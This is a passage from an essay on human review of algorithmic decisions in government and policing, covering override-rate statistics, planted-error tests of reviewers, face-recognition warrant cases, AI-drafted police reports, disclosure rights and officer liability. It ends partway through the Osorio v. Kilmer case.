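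Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, examined a system that sorts applications for temporary visas by risk. They compared the immigration department's published assessment of the system and an official peer review with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The official documents stressed transparency, safeguards and limited impact. Applicants could not tell how the department reached its decisions and tried to work it out by comparing cases. The wait itself seriously harmed many of them, and the assessment did not adequately capture that harm.

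People who post about visas on Reddit are not typical applicants, since those whose visas arrived on time have little reason to post. The study is more useful for its account of the questionnaire, which consists largely of set questions answered with yes or no or on a scale. The questionnaire covers, among other things, whether there is human oversight. An agency can truthfully answer yes if an officer signs every decision, even if she doesn't read the files.

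Since 2018, the department has also used a tool called Chinook, which condenses visa files into simplified views so that officers can decide faster. Immigration lawyers complained that officers sometimes relied on the condensed version and sent generic refusals that did not address the evidence. The department replied that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. Even if that is true, an officer who sees only a summary cannot notice what it leaves out.

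### What a reviewer needs

Green found three requirements in the policies that called for meaningful oversight. The reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. These correspond roughly to authority, competence and information, which also appear in the Californian rules. Time and independence matter as much but get less attention.

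Formal authority to override a model isn't enough if officers fear how a supervisor will react, as some of the Polish clerks reportedly did. An agency can make overriding easier by requiring the same paperwork whichever way an officer decides, and by not punishing officers for reasonable overrides that turn out to be wrong.

Competence includes knowing where a particular system fails. Knowing that the Catalan risk tool performs poorly for violent young inmates, for example, is more useful to a prison official than a lesson in how machine learning works.

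The officer needs some information that the model did not have. If she sees only the data that went into the score, she can do little except repeat the calculation with less skill. She also needs the reasons for the score, which the Dutch childcare benefit officials lacked.

In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a report for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warned that people may rubber-stamp a computer's decision when they lack the "time, context or skills" to do otherwise. None of the laws above sets a minimum time for review. An agency that gives an officer 90 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day allows her five minutes for each, even if its policy is to review them carefully.

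A reviewer is independent when she forms her judgment without relying on the output or on anyone who wants her to agree with it. The Michigan examiner who picked out Robert Williams's photograph was not independent, because she relied on the same resemblance as the software.

Green doubts that meeting all five conditions would be enough. Judges already have full authority to ignore risk scores, and they often do so to the defendant's disadvantage. In several experiments, explanations made people trust an algorithm more, even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. These are good reasons to treat the conditions as a minimum and then measure how well the reviewers do.

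### Why an override rate proves little

The easiest thing to measure is how often officers override the model's recommendations. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and officers override 50. If every override corrects a mistake, 50 wrong decisions remain. If officers choose the 50 at random, they correct only about five mistakes and introduce about 45 new ones, leaving about 140 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if there had been no review.

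If *c* of the 50 overrides are correct, the number of wrong decisions is (100 − *c*) + (50 − *c*), or 150 − 2*c*. An override rate of 5% is therefore compatible with very different results:

| Correct overrides, out of 50 | Wrong decisions left, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50 |
| 25 | 100 |
| 5 (chosen at random) | 140 |
| 0 | 150 |

Review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. That threshold is harder to meet as the model improves. If only ten of 1,000 recommendations were wrong and officers overrode 50, at least 40 of the overrides would be mistakes.

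Some regulators have nevertheless treated frequent agreement as a warning sign. Green notes that both the European guidance of 2018 and the British guidance of 2020 suggested that a decision might count as solely automated if reviewers agreed with the system too often. An agency could respond by setting its officers an override target. If they met a 10% target by overriding at random, the example above would have about 180 wrong decisions instead of 100, yet the agency's human review would look more meaningful.

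The SCHUFA ruling has a similar difficulty. Banks that refuse nearly everyone with a poor score may be deferring to the score or reaching the same view from their own records, and the agreement rate would be the same in both cases.

Override rates still help supervisors decide what to investigate. If one officer overrides 20% of recommendations and her colleagues 2%, a supervisor should find out why. Green also suggests checking whether officers override differently for different racial groups, which is how economists found the pattern in Virginia's sentences. But someone then has to check whether the overrides were right.

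### Planted errors

The obvious way to test human review is to compare reviewers' decisions with the truth. According to Green, researchers who watched early trials of live face recognition in London did this and found that officers judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The comparison was possible because police could stop people and find out who they were. In most other work, the truth comes out slowly or never. A good system also makes too few mistakes to learn from. At London's rate of about ten a year, it would take four years to collect 40 false alerts.

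An agency can get 40 wrong outputs much faster by planting them. It takes cases where it knows the right answer, attaches a wrong output to each, and mixes them into the officers' normal work. For example, it could label photographs of two similar-looking people a match, or give a high fraud score to an old claim that investigators had cleared. Airports already test their staff this way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The technical fault in Allegheny County, which showed staff the wrong child-welfare scores, was an accidental test of the same kind.

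Suppose that reviewers catch 12 of 40 planted errors, or 30%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%, so the agency can conclude that its reviewers miss more than half of the errors, but it can't estimate the share precisely. If they caught 120 of 400, the interval would narrow to about 26% to 35%.

The agency also needs to count how often reviewers reject correct outputs, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Suppose these reviewers reject 3% of correct outputs. In the earlier example, with 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations, they would catch 30 errors and create 27 new ones, so reviewing all 1,000 files would reduce the number of wrong decisions only from 100 to 97. If the true catch rate is 18%, review would raise the number to 109, and if it is 45%, review would lower it to 82. The agency therefore could not tell from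 the test with 40 planted errors whether its reviewers were helping.

(The calculation counts all errors equally. An agency might reasonably accept several missed fraudsters to avoid one false accusation, and would then give them different weights.)

Errors planted to test reviewers must be as hard to spot as real ones, or the reviewers will look better than they are. The errors a strict face recognition system makes are mostly hard to spot. Planting also makes errors more common, which makes officers more alert, since people are less likely to miss things they see often. This distorts the measurement, but it may be a good reason to keep planting errors.

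The agency must also keep planted errors from reaching the public. This is simple for a benefits claim, because the system can reveal the test as soon as the caseworker clicks "accept". It is much harder when a constable has just been told that the man in front of her is wanted for murder. A police force would have to test her in a training exercise, where she knows somebody is watching.

### Blind decisions and time records

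To measure how much a model's output influences officers, a second officer can decide the same case without seeing the output or the first officer's decision. Suppose that caseworkers who see a fraud score agree with it in 95% of files, and that similar caseworkers who do not see it agree with it in 80% of a random sample. The score then changed the decision in roughly 15% of files. If the second group also agreed with the score 95% of the time, the first group's high agreement would not be evidence of deference.

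Spanish police left many VioGén scores unchanged, and there are arguments about why. The police could give experienced officers a sample of old files with the scores removed and see how often they arrive at the same risk level. The results would settle some of the arguments and give a court some evidence of how strongly an agency "draws" on a score.

Comparing blind decisions with those made using the score does not show which are right. If the score changes 15% of decisions, it may be correcting the caseworkers' mistakes. To find out, the agency has to investigate the files on which the two groups differ, or ask a panel of experts. The method also requires officers to do the same work twice, and it suits files better than encounters. Nobody can repeat a street stop, although a second officer could watch the body camera video up to the moment of the alert.

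The time spent on each case is much easier to collect, since most systems record when an officer opens a file and when she decides. If a typical file takes ten minutes to read and half of the approvals take less than one, the officers cannot have read the file in most of those cases. A long time is much weaker evidence that an officer did read the file, because she can leave it open while she has lunch, and she will learn to do so if her manager sets a minimum time.

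Some good reviews are quick. Three people in Baltimore County rejected the false gun alert within about two minutes, because one look at the picture was enough. It would be more informative than review time alone to record which documents officers opened before they agreed with the model, and whether they spent longer on the cases it got wrong.

### Deciding before seeing the score

Agencies can also have the officer read the file and record a provisional decision before she sees the model's output. She can then change her decision. This should reduce anchoring.

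Green cites two experiments in which people used an algorithm better after first making their own decision. In one of them, published by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, designs that made people think before accepting advice reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more than others. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an agency that asks its staff which design they prefer may well choose a less effective one.

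However, people who decide before seeing a model's advice can still be misled by it. In the skin disease experiment, physicians answered first and still gave up some correct answers after seeing the model's advice. The experiment did not compare this approach with showing the advice from the start, so it does not show that deciding first is useless.

The method also leaves a record of what the officer thought before she saw the output, which may be a more important advantage. The researchers needed both sets of answers to count how many the physicians had corrected and how many they had spoiled. An agency with the same records could count how often the model's output changed its officers' minds and, in cases where the truth became known, how often the change was for the better.

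The main drawback of requiring officers to make a provisional decision before they see the model's output is the time it takes. An agency that buys a model to save its caseworkers from reading every file will lose most of the time saved if they have to read them all first. It could instead require a provisional decision in a random tenth of cases, which would take far less time and still provide the measurements. Officers may also become attached to their first answer and reject good advice.

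An officer cannot form a judgment before seeing the model's output when that output is the reason for looking at the case. A constable might not have noticed a man without the alert, so she would have no earlier opinion of him to record. A force could still show a reviewer the two photographs without the word "match" or the score, and mix in pairs that the system had rejected, so that she could not assume every pair was a match.

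### Review as an excuse for a bad tool

Even an excellent reviewer cannot do all of an agency's checking. Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police over its use of live face recognition. He lost in the High Court, but the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in August 2020, reportedly the first successful legal challenge to the technology anywhere. He argued partly that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how their actions could lead to discrimination.

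The police had pointed out that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The Court of Appeal held that this did not discharge the duty, because the force itself had to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and it had not done so. The judges added that people also make mistakes when they identify faces, as courts have long warned juries. An officer who rejects a false match protects the person in front of her, but she sees one match at a time and cannot tell whether the system makes more mistakes about Black women than about other people.

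The ruling did not stop police from using face recognition. Purshouse and Campbell (2022), in *Automated facial recognition and policing*, argue that it left forces plenty of room to continue after minor changes to the legal framework. But the ruling did establish that an agency cannot rely on its officers' vigilance instead of testing the tools it gives them.

Green argues more broadly that rules on human oversight can do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. A rule that permits an algorithm on condition that someone oversees it gives false reassurance if people cannot reliably correct the algorithm. It also lets an agency promote the algorithm's accuracy, then play down its influence when criticized. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but described it as merely a "second opinion" for staff when critics attacked it. If officials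 do not trust an algorithm unless people override it often, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

Green finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But consulting a score is pointless if it cannot change any sentence. If it can, the court needed to ask whether the score was good enough, even though judges keep their discretion.

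Green would make the institution, rather than the officer, the main safeguard. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing. Green would ban some uses outright, including police face recognition. For other uses, the agency would have to show that the algorithm is reliable and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgment. It would also have to test whether people make better decisions with the algorithm than without it, first in experiments with ordinary people and then with the officers themselves. Elected representatives or the public would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the council has debated and approved it.

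Green's proposal allows that some reviewers succeed, and under it an agency would have to show that its own do. This answers the objection that Green is too pessimistic about reviewers. The Allegheny County staff caught many wrong scores, as Green acknowledges, and the county could have used those results to show that its reviewers succeed.

The burden of proof is a more serious difficulty. Agencies don't have to prove that their officers decide well without an algorithm, and some officers decide badly. If approval takes two years, people will suffer from officers' mistakes that a better tool would have prevented. Green's experiments compare officers with and without the tool, so they would measure this difference, but only after the delay. A limited trial with close monitoring might be a better compromise for tools whose errors are easy to reverse, such as one that decides which benefit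 claims to process first.

Public approval has weaknesses too. A council could approve a harsh system because most voters do not expect to appear on a watchlist or claim benefits. A council also cannot help when the system gets a particular case wrong. It could not have known in advance that London's cameras would mistake Shaun Thompson for his brother, so somebody had to listen to him on the street. Green accepts this and does not propose removing the human reviewer.

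*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) would give courts a larger role. An American agency would keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, its test results and every new version. Judges would defer to the agency if it had properly audited the system against set standards for quality, fairness and accuracy. A single audit can cover thousands of decisions, so it takes much less work than examining each one in court. A significant change to the model would require a new procedure.

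Judges may rubber-stamp audits, just as officers rubber-stamp scores. An audit would also have to cover both the software and the people, including what the people do after a review, which is where Baltimore County's procedure failed.

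## The reasons and records an officer must give

Officers usually have to explain a search before they start it. In England and Wales, section 2 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act requires a constable to take reasonable steps to tell a person what she is looking for and why she suspects him. Under Code A, she should explain her grounds by referring to information about him or to something he did. She must normally also write the grounds down, and he can ask for a copy. In *Osman v DPP* (1999), the court held a search unlawful only because the officers had not given their names and station.

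The explanation gives people a chance to correct a mistake on the spot. Suppose a constable tells a man that a camera has matched him to someone on the watchlist, and shows him the photograph. If it is a picture of his brother, as in Shaun Thompson's case, he can tell her. But if she can only tell him that the system flagged him, he has no specific claim to dispute. That explanation probably would not satisfy Code A, and a court later deciding whether her suspicion was reasonable would have no more information than he had.

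American officers have to explain less to the person they stop or arrest. In *Devenpeck*, the Supreme Court called it good practice to tell people why they are under arrest, but said it had never held that the Constitution requires this. Some states require more. California, for example, has required officers since 2024 to state the reason for a traffic stop before asking questions. But American officers mostly give their reasons to judges, in warrant applications and at hearings.

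### What a judge needs to know about a face search

The suspect is not there when a judge reads a warrant application, so nobody points out what the officer left out. If the officer writes that a face search identified the suspect, the judge needs to know how good the picture was, how many other people the search returned, how they scored, and whether anything points away from the suspect. She needs these facts to judge whether the match is a strong lead or just someone who looks similar.

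In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the US Supreme Court let defendants challenge the truth of an officer's sworn statement supporting a warrant. The defendant has to show that the officer included a falsehood knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The trial court then disregards the false part. If the rest does not establish probable cause, the warrant is void and the prosecution cannot use the evidence obtained under it.

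Ohio's courts also apply the rule to omissions, as Calabrese (2025) explained for a state appeals court in *State v. Tolbert*. An omission counts as a false statement if the officer meant it to mislead the judge or was reckless about whether it would. The missing fact must also be important enough to have defeated probable cause. "Reckless" means that the officer had serious doubts about the truth. This test suits face recognition poorly, because an officer who has never learned how often these searches go wrong has no doubts. His department's failure to train him may therefore help to keep the warrant valid.

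The Tolbert case began on 14 February 2024, when a street camera in Cleveland filmed a man shooting another man in the back. The gunman ran towards a house at 403 East 152nd Street. Six days later, detectives watching the street saw a man whose clothes, build, hair and walk were similar to the gunman's go from the area of the house to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to a regional intelligence centre, which ran them through Clearview. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), the search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert.

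In his application to search Tolbert's flat, the detective wrote that the police had "received an identification" from the centre and had learned that the man was on parole at that address. He did not mention face recognition, the other people in the results, or the centre's disclaimer that results were only leads, which investigators had to verify independently. A judge signed the warrant, and the police found a gun and a black Adidas tracksuit.

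In January 2025 the trial judge threw out this evidence, comparing the centre to an anonymous informant. The appeals court reversed the ruling that September but did not decide that the warrant was valid. It sent the case back because the trial judge had not determined whether the detective had lied or been reckless, or whether the rest of the application was enough to support the warrant. It also wanted findings under an Ohio rule about hidden inferences, which are conclusions that an officer presents as facts. These matter more if they bear directly on probable cause and if the reasoning behind them is complex. A face match reported as "an identification" seems to meet both conditions.

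On 6 January 2026 the trial judge made the missing findings on falsehood, ruled that the detective's statements had been deliberately false or reckless, and excluded the evidence again. The state appealed three days later, and the appeal was still undecided in June, according to Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026). The Record's *Prosecutors say they can’t obtain murder conviction after judge throws out evidence* reports that prosecutors have said they cannot convict Tolbert without the evidence.

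The result may turn on whether the courts see a falsehood or an omission. If "received an identification" was false, they strike it out, and the parole address probably goes with it. If the detective only left out the disclaimer and the other candidates, they add those facts and ask whether a judge would still have signed. That question is much harder for Tolbert. The police had filmed a man leaving the area of one house, and the search produced someone who, they believed, was on parole there. A lookalike chosen from billions of pictures would be very unlikely to have the same address. (Tolbert disputes that the parole records showed it.)

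So the detective might well have got his warrant by being candid. The search could not show whether the man in the shop was the gunman. The detective's only evidence for that was the clothes, build, hair and walk, and the word "identification" made it easy for the judge to miss this.

The alleged omissions in a Florida case are worse. In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. Police later arrested Robert Dillon, who lives more than 300 miles away, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. Dillon sued in June 2026. No court has yet tested the allegations as stated in his complaint, ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026).

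According to the complaint, an officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's security video. The man's face in the picture was partly in shadow and turned away. A sergeant at another agency apparently ran the picture and reported "a 93% match on facial features". The investigating officer repeated the figure in his warrant application. He added that the restaurant's manager had picked the same man out of a set of photographs, as if this were separate evidence.

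The complaint also lists what he allegedly knew and left out:

- The manager had called the suspect a regular customer, and Dillon lived in Fort Myers.
- Dillon had denied everything by phone and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose.
- The county's plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles around the day of the incident.
- The manager had been busy and had not seen everything that happened between the man and the girl.

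Some of these facts are stronger than others. Plate readers miss many journeys, and a man can borrow a car. But people rarely become regulars at a McDonald's 300 miles from home, and a judge can see that problem without understanding algorithms.

The application could not have included the number of other candidates, because the sergeant allegedly never passed it on and there is no sign that the investigator asked. *Franks* is of little help when an officer never had the information, because it applies to officers who hide what they know. A department that wants judges fully informed therefore has to require officers to ask for such information before they apply for a warrant.

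### Reports that the officer did not write

Officers increasingly use language models to write their reports. In a typical system, software transcribes body camera audio and a language model turns the transcript into a police report, which the officer is supposed to check and edit (Fair and Just Prosecution, *AI-Generated Police Reports*, 2025). The ACLU (2024) points out that such reports are often the only official account of an incident.

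In November 2026 a court in Maricopa County, Arizona, refused to rely on an AI-assisted police report. A state trooper had arrested Anthony Quidera on 29 October for drunk driving, after allegedly seeing him drive at 100 miles per hour and smelling alcohol on his breath. His report ended with a notice that Truleo AI had helped to generate it and that it reflected "the officer's own observations and recollections". Daniel Fenzel, the court commissioner at the first hearing, said he could not meaningfully weigh whether AI had written some or all of the allegations. He was therefore "unable to determine probable cause at this time" and released Quidera, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026). Prosecutors could still pursue the case. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) adds that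 Quidera then missed his next court date.

Fenzel had reason for concern, because a finding of probable cause rests on what a person swears to have seen, and he could not tell which sentences the trooper had supplied. But the trooper's department requires its officers to check each draft against the video and take responsibility for it, and one question to the trooper under oath might have settled the matter. The ruling also unfortunately disadvantages officers who disclose their use of the software, since a trooper who had used it without saying so would probably have obtained the finding.

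Later that month Fenzel ruled on an arrest in the nearby town of Gilbert, where an officer had used Draft One, a similar product from the police equipment company Axon. He found no probable cause for the most serious charge because the report gave too little sign that the alleged victim had feared immediate injury. He found probable cause for two lesser charges but gave the report limited weight because it did not explain how much the AI had contributed, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026). He therefore objects to unexplained use of AI but has not banned it.

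The county's prosecutors responded with a standard notice for officers to copy. In substance, it describes AI as "solely an administrative writing aid" for matters such as grammar and organisation, and names the officer as the source of every fact. This could make things worse, because Draft One writes the first version of a report from the audio, and an officer who used it and signed the notice might be signing something untrue. A notice repeated word for word in every report also gives a judge no information about any particular report.

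Police reports record why an officer was suspicious, and prosecutors and judges use them to decide whether the suspicion was good enough. The law professor Andrew Ferguson argues that when a language model writes the report, some of the suspicion may come from the model, which predicts likely words and does not retrieve facts. He calls this deeper problem "generative suspicion". Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* quotes a description of the model as "more like an infinite Magic 8 Ball than an encyclopedia".

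Some of the resulting mistakes are harmless because they are absurd. In Heber City, Utah, a draft described an officer turning into a frog, apparently because a Disney film was playing in the background, Techdirt reported. Other mistakes are far easier to miss, such as a Draft One report in Seattle that put an officer at a scene where he had not been. According to GeekWire, prosecutors there learned of the error and told police in 2024 that they would not accept reports written with AI, and Axon replied that officers should edit, review and approve every draft.

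An officer's reasons are harder to check against video than the facts she reports. Suppose an officer stops a man only because her handset shows an alert. On the recording, she asks him why he is nervous. The model that drafts her report was trained on thousands of passages in which a suspect is nervous, looks around and avoids eye contact, so it writes that the man "appeared nervous and repeatedly looked away". She reads this two hours later, at the end of her shift. He may well have looked away, so she signs it in good faith. The report now gives a second ground for the stop, which played no part in her decision.

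Neither English nor American law counts a ground that the officer did not have at the time. But a court can enforce this only if it can tell when the reason first appeared, and a smoothly written report makes that nearly impossible. Some officers invented grounds or copied stock phrases from one report to the next long before language models existed. An officer who knowingly lies may give herself away under questioning, but one who has adopted the model's account as her own memory will sound sincere because she believes it.

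California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, deals with part of this. An officer who uses AI to write all or part of a report must disclose it, name the program and sign to confirm that she has reviewed the report and that its facts are true. Her agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, and a record of who used the AI and which footage it worked from. The draft and the record are more useful than the disclosure. Truleo's notice in Arizona disclosed the use of AI, and Fenzel learned nothing from it. With the first draft, a defence lawyer can see that "repeatedly looked away" came from the software and then check the video for it.

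A draft written by software cannot show what the officer was thinking before she read it. An agency could record this with little effort by having her dictate her grounds in two or three sentences before the software writes anything.

### Stops that begin somewhere else

Officers sometimes give a true reason for a stop that conceals what led to it. In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that the US Border Patrol has units that analyse financial and other data and pass the results to local police. The police then stop people whom nobody suspects of a particular crime.

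Kyle Olson was driving across Montana in May when a highway patrol sergeant stopped him for an obstructed number plate. A Border Patrol analyst had alerted the sergeant after seeing "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" and looking at Olson's criminal history. Officers tested Olson's blood and charged him with drunk or drugged driving, and later with intending to distribute marijuana found in the car. The Border Patrol would not tell reporters what financial data it uses or whether it gets warrants, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*. It is unclear whether a machine-learning model or just the analyst picked him out.

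PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with suspicious travel patterns* describes a related Border Patrol programme in which an algorithm flags cars based on where they have been and which route they took. Local police then stop the drivers for things like speeding, tinted windows or a dangling air freshener.

American law mostly allows police to use a traffic offence as the stated reason for a stop prompted by a model's tip. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a traffic stop is lawful if the driver committed a traffic offence, whatever the officer's true motive. Under *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), however, the police may not prolong the stop beyond the time needed for the traffic matter unless they have reasonable suspicion of another offence. If they rely on the tip for that suspicion, they have to defend it. If they can say that they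 smelled marijuana at the window, they need never mention the tip. Lawyers use the term "parallel construction" for building a second, presentable trail of evidence to hide how a case began. English police could do something similar, since they can stop any vehicle on a road without giving a reason.

When officers hide the lead behind a stop, nobody can find out how good it was. A Texas driver named Schott spent more than an hour at the roadside while deputies searched his car and found nothing. According to the San Antonio Observer, the deputies belonged to a group chat in which federal agents traded details about drivers, and some messages were set to delete themselves. If the paperwork shows only a traffic stop, the failed search is not counted as an error by the system. Successful leads result in prosecutions that people remember, so the system looks better than it is.

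Police have good reasons to protect some sources. An informant may be killed if his name comes out. Disclosing a scoring method carries no such danger, though smugglers might learn to avoid the patterns it looks for. Courts already deal with informants by letting a judge see the details in private, and they could do the same for scoring methods, but only if somebody tells the judge there was a lead.

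### What the person affected can find out

People who know that a model was involved in a decision about them may still be unable to learn the reasons for its output. This happened in the case that led to the leading European ruling. An Austrian phone company refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet suggested she might not pay. When she asked how the assessment had been made, Dun & Bradstreet claimed trade secrecy.

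In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the person assessed was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A formula or a full technical description would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough. For a benefits claimant, that could mean learning that his score would have stayed below the threshold if he had not changed address twice that year, a claim he can check and dispute.

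When a company claims that information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. A country may not exempt trade secrets from disclosure outright. This compromise is sensible because it stops the company from deciding for itself what to keep secret.

The right to an explanation of the model belongs to people subject to automated decisions. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a score can count as an automated decision if an official nearly always follows it. If a caseworker considers the file and reaches her own view, the claimant may lose this right, even though the score influenced her. The EU's AI Act would fill much of this gap once its rules for high-risk systems apply, because it gives people a right to learn what part such a system played in a decision about them. Police data comes under separate rules with weaker rights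 of access.

American defendants depend on what a court will order prosecutors to hand over. In Florida, Willie Lynch said a face search had wrongly identified him as a drug dealer, but he could not get enough information about the search to challenge it. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose details of a face search, including the system's error rates, the picture submitted and the other candidates.

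English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, so a defendant who blames the computer starts at a disadvantage. Until 2000, the prosecution had to prove that a computer was working properly before it could use the computer's records. Parliament dropped that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it burdensome and ineffective, and the presumption replaced it.

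From 1999 the Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, which sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Courts convicted more than 900 of the people who ran local branches, mostly for theft or false accounting, and the Post Office brought most of the cases. Many defendants said the system was wrong, but they did not get the error logs they needed to prove it, which only the Post Office and Fujitsu had. In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs could have caused the shortfalls. In 2024 Parliament passed an act that quashed the convictions of hundreds of people.

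From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption, in criminal cases, that a computer was working correctly. It wanted to focus on evidence generated by software and exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. A face match or a fraud score would count as software-generated evidence. The call did not itself change the law. Changing it would take an act of Parliament or a ruling from the higher courts.

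The presumption that a computer was working properly is poorly suited to machine-learning models. Horizon's false shortfalls were malfunctions, but a face recognition system can return a lookalike even when it is working properly. The presumption therefore establishes only that the software calculated the score correctly. Prosecutors would still have to show how much weight the score deserves as evidence, and defence lawyers should insist that they do.

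### An adequate record

These cases suggest what an officer or her agency should keep whenever a model's output contributes to a decision about someone:

- the exact input, such as the picture submitted, where it came from and any editing
- the output as the officer saw it, with the score, the threshold, the software version, any warning and the other candidates
- her grounds in her own words, recorded before any software drafts the report
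- what she checked and what she found, including anything that pointed the other way
- the first AI draft, if there was one, and her changes to it
- the tip or alert that started the case, even if the stop had another lawful reason

Software can save most of the record automatically, but the officer has to add her grounds for acting and the checks she made, which might take a minute for a street stop. The agency must also keep the record long enough for the person affected to challenge the decision, and give it to whoever reviews the case.

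A good record can be short. The Cleveland detective could have replaced his sentence about an identification with something like this: "A face search using a picture from the shop returned eight photographs, two of which show a man we believe is on parole at this address. The search does not show that he is the gunman. I believe he is, based on his clothes, build, hair and walk."

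## Who is held liable when the decision is wrong

People wrongly arrested because of a face match may have good evidence of the officer's mistakes and still get no compensation. In the United States, proving their innocence is not enough. Angela Lipps has sued both the detective and the City of Fargo because the two claims have different requirements, and she could win only one of them.

### Suing an officer in the United States

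A federal statute from 1871, usually called section 1983, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. For a wrongful arrest, the claimant normally has to show that the officer lacked probable cause. An officer who had probable cause is not liable, even if he arrested the wrong person.

Qualified immunity may still protect an officer who lacked probable cause. The Supreme Court put this doctrine into roughly its present form in *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982). An official owes no damages unless he violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. To show this, the claimant usually has to find an earlier ruling by the Supreme Court or the regional appeals court on facts similar enough that any reasonable officer would have known he was breaking the law.

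People who have suffered serious harm can still lose under this test. Mack Howell spent about six years in prison for an armed robbery before Michigan prosecutors agreed to vacate his conviction. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled against him in his civil rights suit because the detective had not violated clearly established law by the way he handled a photo line-up or by failing to flag another suspect, according to Law360's *Mich. Judge Tosses Exonerated Man's Civil Rights Suit* (2026).

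New technology makes the test harder to meet, because the first people police wrongly arrest using it have no earlier case to cite. Since *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), judges have been free to grant immunity because the law was unclear without deciding what the law is. When they do, the next claimant still has no precedent to cite. Obvious violations are an exception. In *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002), guards had handcuffed an Alabama prisoner to a post in the sun for seven hours, and the Supreme Court held that he did not need a precedent with closely similar facts.

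The usual argument for qualified immunity is that officers have to act quickly and cannot be expected to predict how courts will rule. This argument is stronger for a patrol officer who has just received a live alert than for a detective who spends weeks preparing a warrant application.

A warrant gives the officer partial protection. The Supreme Court held in *Malley v. Briggs* (1986) that an officer who obtains a warrant is still liable if a reasonably competent officer would have known that the application did not establish probable cause. However, in *Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012), the Court treated a judge's approval as strong evidence that the officers had acted reasonably, and it also gave weight to approval by their superiors and a prosecutor. An officer who misled the judge can lose this protection.

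Judges have absolute immunity for their judicial decisions, and prosecutors have it for most of what they do in bringing a case. A judge who approves a weak application makes it harder to hold the officer liable but takes on no liability for the approval.

Cities cannot claim qualified immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city is not liable just because it employs the officer. The claimant must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Poor training counts only if the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights. So a city that forbids arrests based on a match alone has a useful defence, even if its officers ignore the rule, unless the claimant can prove that ignoring it was the custom.

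Claimants often sue every party they can. Robert Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), over his arrest for the incident at a Florida McDonald's, names the City of Jacksonville Beach, two individuals, and the sheriff of Jacksonville "in his official capacity". A claim against the sheriff in that capacity is in effect a claim against his office, so Dillon has to meet the *Monell* test. Dillon also asks for a permanent injunction. Qualified immunity is no defence to that, because it protects officials only from damages.

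### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

The first of these obstacles was overcome, at least for now, in a Kentucky case in November 2026. On 30 August 2024, a man had tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using what was probably a fake Texas driving licence. The teller refused and he left. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a picture from the bank's security camera through face recognition software. The software returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man.

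Kilmer decided that the suspect was Osorio. According to *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), the lawsuit does not explain why, but it alleges that Kilmer did nothing more to confirm the match and that Osorio looked very different from the man at the bank. Both were Black men with facial hair, but their haircuts, head shapes and features differed. Kilmer wrote in the criminal complaint that he had used "investigatory tools" to identify the suspect, and did not mention AI.

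Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where a grand jury indicted him on felony forgery charges. He spent more than two weeks in jail before his release on bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May, after he proved he had been at work in Nebraska at the time. He sued Kilmer in January 2026 for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

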